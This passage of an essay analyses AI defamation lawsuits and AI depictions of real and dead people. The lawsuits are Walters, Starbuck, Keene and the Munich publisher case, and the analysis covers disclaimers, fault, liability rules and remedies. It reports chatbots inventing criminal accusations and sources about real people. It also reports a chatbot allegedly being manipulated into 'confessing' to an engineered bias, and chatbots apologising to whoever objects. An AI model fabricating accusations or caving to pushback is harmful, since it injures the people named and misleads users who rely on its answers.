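If a private person, such as a baker, shoplifted thirty years ago, a right to accurate data gives no reason to withhold an accurate report of it. The dignitary account gives a reason if the user is merely curious. The consequential account can too, because a true accusation also hurts the person it is about. If the report does the baker more harm than it does the user good, then b is negative, and the model should stay silent even if it is certain. The 2025 Model Spec takes this more cautious approach and forbids giving out sensitive information about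 people even if it is available online.

The accounts disagree about how far satire may go. A crude sexual cartoon of the prime minister deceives nobody and may not measurably harm a politician who is used to insults. Kirkpatrick's right doesn't clearly forbid it, because no one would take the cartoon for the prime minister's own act. Only the dignitary account gives a firm reason to refuse. But political cartoonists have always degraded their subjects to some extent, so a model that followed this account strictly would produce fairly mild satire. It seems reasonable to refuse sexual images of real people and to allow most other ridicule when the target holds power.

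The nude is a harder case if the person in the photograph has agreed to it. A couple who make such pictures of each other don't wrong each other on any of the three accounts, apart from the risk of a leak, which adults may choose to take. But the model can't tell this couple from the colleague with the holiday photographs. Trusting everyone would expose many women to what Jane Doe went through, which is worse than denying the couple a minor pleasure. Until a system can check consent with the person depicted, as Sora did for its users, refusing is the better policy.

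If the dentist really does recommend the product to her patients, the endorsement resembles the flattering quotation, and the accounts disagree about it in the same way. A model can still help without forging her words by writing a draft headed "for the dentist's approval", which is ordinary ghostwriting. A dishonest user could delete the heading, but he, not the model, would then be forging her endorsement.

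A dead person can't approve a depiction of themselves. In October 2025, OpenAI paused Sora's depictions of Martin Luther King Jr. after his estate complained about disrespectful videos, including one of him swearing during a famous speech. In a statement quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Halts Depictions of MLK After 'Disrespectful' Videos* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged the free speech interests in depicting historical figures but said that public figures and their families should ultimately control their likenesses. California law gives a public figure's heirs rights over the person's likeness for 70 years after death.

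Family control over depictions of the dead makes more sense for realistic video than for written dialogue, because a video that looks and sounds like a real recording can pass for evidence of what the person did. A teacher who wants a written debate between two dead presidents for class shouldn't have to trace their descendants, and if heirs could veto invented speech, they could veto most historical novels.

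Families also sometimes object on behalf of the person who died. *OpenAI Tightens Sora Rules on Dead-Celeb Clips*, in International Business Times UK, quotes Zelda Williams, the daughter of the actor Robin Williams, as saying of AI clips of her father that "it's NOT what he'd want". The consequential account can easily count her distress, but she was appealing to his wishes, which it can count only if people can be harmed after they die. The rights-based account requires only that a person's say over their own image can continue after their death.

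## Liability for false statements, and how the wrong can be repaired

Even a model that follows good rules will sometimes generate a false statement that someone committed a crime. That person can sue, but judges developed defamation law for human speakers, who choose their words and usually know who they are talking to.

The requirements for proving defamation differ by jurisdiction. In Delaware, for example, the plaintiff must show that a defamatory statement about them reached someone else, that the recipient would understand it as defamatory, and that it caused an injury. American plaintiffs generally must also prove that the defendant was at fault. With an AI output, it can be hard to show who read it, whether a reasonable reader would take it as fact, who was at fault, and what damage it did.

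### Four lawsuits

Mark Walters is an American radio host who campaigns for gun rights. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights group to which both men had ties. ChatGPT first replied that it couldn't open the link he had given it, but after more prompting it falsely stated that the lawsuit accused Walters of embezzling the group's money. According to Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, Riehl knew within 90 minutes that this claim was wrong. He never published the claim. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia and lost in May 2025 without a trial.

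The activist Robby Starbuck, who had already sued Meta, sued Google for $15 million in October 2025, according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*. He lists 22 statements that Google's AI tools allegedly made about him between August and October that year, including that women had accused him of sexual assault and that he had shot a man in the leg. Google has not argued that any of the statements is true. It said his complaints mostly concerned errors by an older chatbot, Bard, and that it had dealt with those errors in 2023, but all 22 statements date from 2025.

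On 24 July 2026 a Delaware judge refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). At this stage she had to accept Starbuck's factual allegations and ask only whether he could possibly win, so her ruling doesn't show that any of the allegations is true.

The television series *Black Bird* is based on the story of James Keene, an author who describes himself as a former FBI operative. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) sets out his allegation that in May 2025 Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. The series is about his attempt to get a confession from a suspected serial killer, so the summary may have merged the two men, much as Bing did with the two Battles.

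In the last case, from Germany, someone searched for a Munich publisher's name with the German word for "scam". Google's AI Overview began with "Yes" and described subscription traps and unreachable customer service, but it had mixed in information about unrelated firms. On 28 May 2026 the Munich Regional Court I (2026) ordered Google to stop making most of these statements about the publisher and its subsidiary. Both plaintiffs are companies, but the court based their claim on a corporate version of the personality right, and a human plaintiff's claim should be at least as strong.

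| Case | Result so far | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI | OpenAI won, May 2025 | No reported appeal |
| Starbuck v. Google | Judge refused to dismiss, July 2026 | Allegations unproven; evidence-gathering comes next |
| Keene v. Google | Judge let part of the case proceed, September 2026 | Allegations unproven; Keene amended his complaint on 14 October |
| Munich publishers v. Google | Court granted most of an injunction, May 2026 | Provisional; Google reportedly plans to appeal |

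Security Management reports that Google announced an appeal against the Munich ruling, but in the quoted statement Google says only that it is reviewing the decision, which is "not yet final". Google had one month to appeal, and TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries* says it is not known whether the company did.

### Who read it?

Telling one other person is enough for defamation, but the victim has to show that somebody was told. That is harder with a chatbot's answer, which normally appears on one user's screen, than with a newspaper, which anyone can buy.

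Starbuck says two people approached him in 2025 about output they had received from Google's AI. One asked about assault allegations, and the other apparently believed Starbuck had joined the Capitol riot. His lawyer admitted in court that both people may be hard to identify.

Starbuck's complaint also says that Google's AI gave false information about him to 2,843,917 users, a figure that came from the chatbot itself. Google pointed out that he was asking the court to believe one statement from a system he accused of constantly making things up. Adams replied that the chatbot might have access to a count of its users and have given the correct number, and that this possibility was enough for now.

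The figure deserves very little trust outside a court that has to give the plaintiff the benefit of the doubt. A chatbot ordinarily can't see what it has told other people, and an invented number can be as precise as a real one. Google's records may give a better figure, and Starbuck can now ask for them.

### Whose statement is it?

In Munich, Google argued that it merely displays other people's information automatically. On that view, an AI Overview is like an ordinary list of search results, and Google is liable only after somebody points out an obvious violation. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had adopted this rule for search results in 2018, because a search engine can't investigate every page it links to and the internet would be unusable without search engines.

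The Munich judges thought neither reason applied to AI Overviews. Google can compare an Overview with its sources without contacting anybody, and people can find their way around the internet without one. The Overview about the publisher also answered the user's question in its own words, under its own headings. Above all, it contained claims that weren't in any of the sources. The first source it cited, a law firm's article, didn't mention the publisher.

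The judges added that if Google weren't responsible for these claims, the publisher would have nobody to sue, because the websites had never made them. This argument is strong for fabrications but weaker when an Overview accurately summarises a false article, since the victim can then sue whoever wrote it.

PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* describes an earlier German case, decided in Frankfurt in September 2025. The court accepted that a false AI Overview could be unlawful, but still dismissed a surgeon's claim because the summary turned out not to be false.

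In the United States, the same dispute concerns Section 230, a 1996 law that bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. This is why people generally can't sue a social network over what its users post. But anyone who helps create or develop information counts as a provider of it, so the law doesn't protect a company for what it contributes itself.

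Section 230 protects search engines, which select and shorten other people's text. A chatbot company can argue that it should be protected too, because its model only recombines what other people wrote, in response to a user's prompt. One reply is that no one else wrote that Walters had embezzled money. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), in which the American free speech scholar Eugene Volokh discusses the Starbuck case, takes the position that Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content.

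The reply seems right for invented accusations. If a chatbot accurately quotes a defamatory blog post and names the author, the company has a much better case for protection. Jeffery Battle's case falls in between, because Bing only combined other people's true statements about two different men, but combining them was the summary's only error.

Few American courts have had to decide the issue. Google didn't rely on Section 230 when it asked Adams to dismiss Starbuck's case. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) describes a ruling in another case, *Bouck*, that let claims proceed on the theory that a platform can become a "creator" of unlawful content through its generative AI tools. That court also ruled before considering any evidence, and other courts don't have to follow its ruling.

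### Does a disclaimer help?

Walters lost partly because of the warnings Riehl had seen. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that under Georgia law, a statement is defamatory only if people could reasonably understand it as describing actual facts about the plaintiff. The judge decided that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position couldn't have understood ChatGPT's answer that way. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT invented things, had seen repeated warnings, and knew that the lawsuit was more recent than the model's information.

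In his brief, quoted in Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025), Walters had compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who begins, "I don't know if this is true or not, but …" Most of us would still blame the gossip. But according to an analysis by the think tank AEI, the ruling has the benefit of encouraging companies to be open about their products' faults. Goldman observes that if such disclaimers are enough to defeat a claim, lawsuits over hallucinations are pointless.

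The Munich judges gave much less weight to Google's argument that informed users don't blindly trust AI and can check the links. They compared AI Overviews to newspaper front pages. German courts have long accepted that many people read only the headline, so a publisher can't defend a false headline by pointing to the article inside. The judges also noted that Google's argument undermined its own product, since a summary that people had to check against every source would save them little time.

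AI Overviews now end with the line "AI responses may include mistakes" in small grey type. TCI Law says it is unclear from the judgment whether this line was there when the false claims appeared, and doubts that such an inconspicuous notice would be enough. People who open ChatGPT have at least chosen to use a chatbot, but some people who see an AI Overview only wanted a search engine.

The Georgia and Munich rulings may both be right about the readers they considered. Riehl was a sceptical journalist with access to the real lawsuit, unlike someone who glances at a search page. But a general rule that disclaimers defeat defamation claims would be a mistake. In Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments, even warning people that a particular video was fake removed only about half of its effect. It would be more sensible to count a warning among a company's precautions, and to reduce the damages if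 the warning reduced the harm.

The other American judges have put off the question. Adams didn't know what Google's disclaimers had said or who had seen them. In Keene's case, the court treated whether a disclaimer had appeared at all as a disputed fact. In *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, Tedone (2026) expects disclaimers to become less persuasive as people rely more on AI.

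Adams also rejected the idea that the reader must believe the accusation. In Delaware it is enough that a recipient would understand it as defamatory. If your neighbour tells your boss that you steal from the till, your neighbour can have defamed you even if your boss doesn't believe it.

### Whose fault is it?

Walters could not prove negligence or actual malice. He argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT when it knew the chatbot would make things up. The judge replied that, under this argument, OpenAI would be liable for every mistake, however careful the company was. Walters needed to show what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, and he offered no evidence of that. He also did not challenge OpenAI's expert, who called the company's efforts to prevent errors "industry-leading".

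Goldman points out that a company as big as OpenAI more or less sets the industry's standard, so it will probably always meet that standard. But future plaintiffs may have better evidence than Walters did. A lawyer could point to Artificial Analysis' tests and ask why OpenAI's latest model guesses so much more often than Google's models. OpenAI would have to answer, and could say that its model knows more and that the tests' questions weren't about private people.

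Actual malice is harder to prove, because the plaintiff must show that the people responsible for the statement knew it was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The judge in Walters's case found no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known what ChatGPT would tell Riehl. Starbuck says he had told Google about the problem. He complained publicly on X in December 2023 and February 2024. A Google employee who had been in touch with him then wrote that she had tried and failed to help, and had resigned. Google's legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and the first of the 22 statements in the lawsuit dates from 14 August.

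Nobody has yet shown the court what the letters said, so they may be less damning than they sound. A letter complaining about a false claim that Starbuck joined the Capitol riot would warn Google about that claim, but not obviously that the chatbot would invent a shooting. Adams accepted only that the letters might have identified the same 22 falsehoods and reached the people who could have stopped those falsehoods.

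Starbuck also relies on an alleged admission by Google's AI of a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Judge Adams called this theory "sensational", a word Calvert (2026) repeats in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, but she kept it in the case because she couldn't rule out, without evidence, that the chatbot understood its own design. Google suspects that somebody manipulated the chatbot into giving that answer. A chatbot that readily invents accusations against Starbuck could just as easily invent one against Google, so it is hard to see why the alleged admission should count for much.

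Adams also mentions an allegation that Google's AI makes up its sources, and notes that courts have accepted fabrication as evidence of actual malice. That makes sense for a human reporter, who can't invent a source without knowing it. But a model can invent a source without anybody at Google knowing. Rules about human speakers can mislead us about machines, and here the mistake would favour the plaintiff.

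The Munich judges avoided all of these difficulties. In German law, fault matters when the victim seeks compensation, but a court can order someone to stop repeating a falsehood without finding them at fault.

### What damage did it do?

Walters admitted under oath that he had suffered no actual damage. He also couldn't get punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction.

Starbuck claims emotional distress. He says he fears that somebody will attack him or his family over crimes he didn't commit, especially since the assassination of the political commentator Charlie Kirk. He also says the FBI is investigating death threats against him. Adams held that distress was enough for the case to go ahead, even without evidence of damage to his reputation. It may be hard to prove how much of his fear Google's AI caused, because a well-known activist can receive threats for other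 reasons.

Keene's complaint shows how little guidance there is on setting damages for such injuries. It seeks at least $2.5 million on its first page but "$250.000.000" later, apparently a hundred times as much. Bot Mutiny found no explanation for the difference.

### Which rule should apply?

Suppose a chatbot falsely accuses 100,000 people of crimes, and each loses an average of $240 a year, like the accountant in the earlier example. The total loss is $24 million a year. For $5 million a year, the company could check accusations against sources and prevent 90% of this loss, or $21.6 million. A second check would cost another $5 million a year and prevent 90% of the remaining $2.4 million, or $2.16 million.

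Under a negligence rule, the company must take precautions that cost less than the harm they prevent. It should therefore pay for the first check but not the second, and its victims bear the remaining $2.4 million. Under strict liability, the company pays for all the harm its falsehoods cause, even if it took every reasonable precaution. It still has no reason to buy the second check, because paying the victims is cheaper. In theory, then, both rules lead to the same precautions, but strict liability spreads the remaining loss among the people who profit from the chatbot or pay to use it. It also spares victims from having to prove what a careful developer would have done, which Walters couldn't do.

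Under strict liability, a company pays for its chatbot's false accusations but earns very little from the true ones. If the chatbot correctly warns you that an email is a scam, you may keep your savings, but the company gets at most a few cents. If it wrongly calls an honest firm a scam, the company may owe that firm thousands. The company's safest policy is then to have the chatbot say nothing bad about anyone. TCI Law argues that such a chatbot would be useless, because people often consult one when they suspect a problem.

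Volokh has proposed that once a victim tells a company about a particular false statement, the company should have to take reasonable steps to stop its chatbot from repeating it. A company that does nothing can no longer claim ignorance, so even a public figure may be able to prove actual malice. American platforms already have a similar duty to take down intimate deepfakes.

A notice rule costs companies little and doesn't discourage them from answering questions. But it doesn't help people who never find out what a chatbot says about them, and it doesn't compensate anyone for harm done before they complained. People can also abuse it. A man with a real fraud conviction could tell the company that the story is false, and the company might find it cheaper to block his name than to check the court records.

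Keene's allegations also raise the problem of deciding what the company has to stop. He says he complained about the murder story in May and June 2025, and that AI Overviews described him as a "successful drug/gun dealer" in July 2026 and a "former drug-dealing kingpin" in September 2026. If the duty covers only the statement in the complaint, the victim has to complain again each time the AI produces a new falsehood. If it covers every future falsehood about Keene, the company comes close to being strictly liable to anyone who has ever complained. A sensible middle course would require the company, after a complaint, to check any accusation about that person against a reliable source. The Munich court left open whether Google's duty should start only with notice, since the publisher had complained twice. But it rejected a further requirement that the violation be obvious, because Google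 can check its summaries against their sources.

A rule more generous to companies could make them immune from claims over hallucinations if they warned users clearly and kept records of what their chatbots had said about people. American courts already give similar protection to some honest errors about public figures, because people who fear being sued for every mistake will say too little. The records would be the most valuable part of the rule. Starbuck wouldn't need to ask a chatbot how many people it had misinformed, and the company could send those people a correction. But the records would also contain a lot about the users, some of whom had typed in the name of a lover or a doctor. And a warning doesn't seem enough to justify immunity if an employer ignores it and the accountant loses a job.

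Product liability won't fill the gap in Europe. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, including software and AI systems. But it covers only death, personal injury, property damage, and the loss or corruption of data. Personal injury includes medically recognised damage to psychological health, so someone who became seriously ill after reading a false murder story about himself might have an argument. Lost clients and a ruined reputation are covered only if they result from one of those harms.

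Even the illness might not be enough, because information is not a product under the directive's preamble. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ruled under the previous directive on an Austrian newspaper's advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, which should have read minutes. A woman who followed the advice was injured, but the court held that wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A company could argue the same about a chatbot's false sentence. The victim could reply that the defect is the software's tendency to invent things, which is a stronger argument against a chatbot than against a newspaper.

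The best approach is probably to combine two duties. A company should have to correct a falsehood regardless of fault, and to pay for harm it could have prevented at reasonable cost, including harm it allows to continue after a complaint. Some innocent people would still have uncompensated losses. That seems acceptable if we are to keep using chatbots to learn about real frauds, although someone who has just lost a job because of a hallucination may reasonably disagree.

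### Money, correction and control

The right remedy also depends on what the wrong was. On the consequential account, it should mainly compensate victims for the harm and deter more of it. Suppose a chatbot does $10,000 of harm to each of 100 people, but only one of them finds out and sues. Compensation costs the company $10,000, although it has done $1 million of harm, so it has little reason to improve. To deter it, the court would have to award a hundred times the plaintiff's loss. Punitive damages can do this, but they give one victim $1 million and the other 99 nothing. A fine from a regulator would deter the company just as well without the windfall.

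On the dignitary account, the company has to withdraw the insult by acknowledging that the victim deserved better. It can do this with a public correction or an apology. A court can do something similar by awarding nominal damages, a token sum that records that the defendant wronged the plaintiff. In 2017, for example, a jury awarded the singer Taylor Swift the one dollar she had requested from a radio host who had groped her. But a correction that costs the publisher nothing may not show much regret, and a printed denial wasn't enough for Princess Soraya.

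A public correction can also spread the accusation. If four people have read that an accountant is a fraudster, a newspaper notice denying it will introduce the accusation to thousands more. Sending the correction to those four people is much better, but a company can do this only if it has kept records of who received the statement.

On the rights-based account, victims should regain control over what the company does with their name, image or data. The natural remedies are an injunction (a court order to stop) and deletion or correction of the data. The Munich court's injunction is a strong example, because Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, and the court can send managers to prison if it can't collect the money. Google had argued that an order was unnecessary because its system no longer produced the text, but the judges said they couldn't rely on an algorithm not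 to produce it again.

Yet the order covers only the particular claims in the two AI Overviews. If Google's model later generates a new false accusation against the publisher, the publisher may have to seek another order. Injunctions work well against a newspaper, which repeats a lie by choice, but less well against a system that may never produce the same falsehood twice.

### Can a chatbot apologise?

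Chatbots usually apologise as soon as someone points out a mistake they have made, which may make the conversation more pleasant but repairs very little.

Someone who apologises properly accepts that they did wrong, shows that they take the victim's complaint seriously, and undertakes not to do it again. A chatbot can produce the right words, but it can't make that commitment, since the same model may repeat the accusation to the next person who asks. It also tends to apologise to whoever objects. If a man who really had been convicted of a crime told a chatbot that its account of the conviction was false, it might well apologise to him too. An apology given so readily is not evidence that the chatbot has recognised a wrong. Likewise, a chatbot's alleged confession that Google designed it to attack conservatives is not evidence that Google did so.

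The apology also usually goes to someone other than the person wronged. If an employer spots a chatbot's false statement about an accountant, the chatbot apologises to the employer, and the accountant knows nothing about it.

A chatbot's apology can still be useful on the consequential account. "I'm sorry, I have no evidence that this person was ever convicted" corrects the reader's belief, and a reader who was about to reject the accountant may change their mind. But the benefit comes from the correction, and the accountant would lose nothing if the chatbot left out "I'm sorry."

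The company can apologise properly, because it can accept responsibility and change its product. According to Keene, Google apologised to him privately and blamed "an unknown error made by their Artificial Intelligence Platform". If that is accurate, it was a poor apology. It blamed the software as if it were not Google's own, and it did nothing for the people who had already read that he was a murderer. An apology also implies a promise to stop, which Google failed to keep if AI Overviews went on making false claims about him for more than a year, as he alleges. Google might reply that it tried to stop them and couldn't, but that excuse would be better if it had told him so.

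### The disbelieved accusation in court

Riehl was in almost the same position as the reader in the case of the disbelieved accusation, so the accountant would probably lose in Georgia for the same reasons Walters did. Tedone thinks a claim like his would also struggle to meet England's serious-harm test.

The accountant might have a better chance in Delaware. The claim wouldn't fail just because the reader disbelieved the story, and plaintiffs needn't prove a financial loss for some kinds of accusation, which traditionally include crimes and professional dishonesty. The accountant would still have to show that the company was at fault. In Germany, the accountant could ask for a court order to stop the chatbot from repeating the story, and European data protection law gives a separate right to have it corrected.

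A large award would make little sense when the only reader was sceptical and the accountant needs a correction rather than compensation. If the company hears about the falsehood and ignores it, an apology is also appropriate, and a court could reasonably award nominal damages. If the chatbot keeps inventing convictions, a regulator can fine the company for all of them together, without waiting for each victim to sue.

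All of this assumes that the accountant finds out. Suppose the company discovers the false answer in its own records, fixes the problem and confirms that only one person saw it. It then has to decide whether to tell the accountant. On the consequential account it probably shouldn't, because the news would cause worry about something that has done no harm and won't happen again. On the rights-based account it should, because the accountant can't exercise a right without knowing that somebody has infringed it. A bank that had briefly recorded a customer as bankrupt would face the same choice, and many of us would want to be told.
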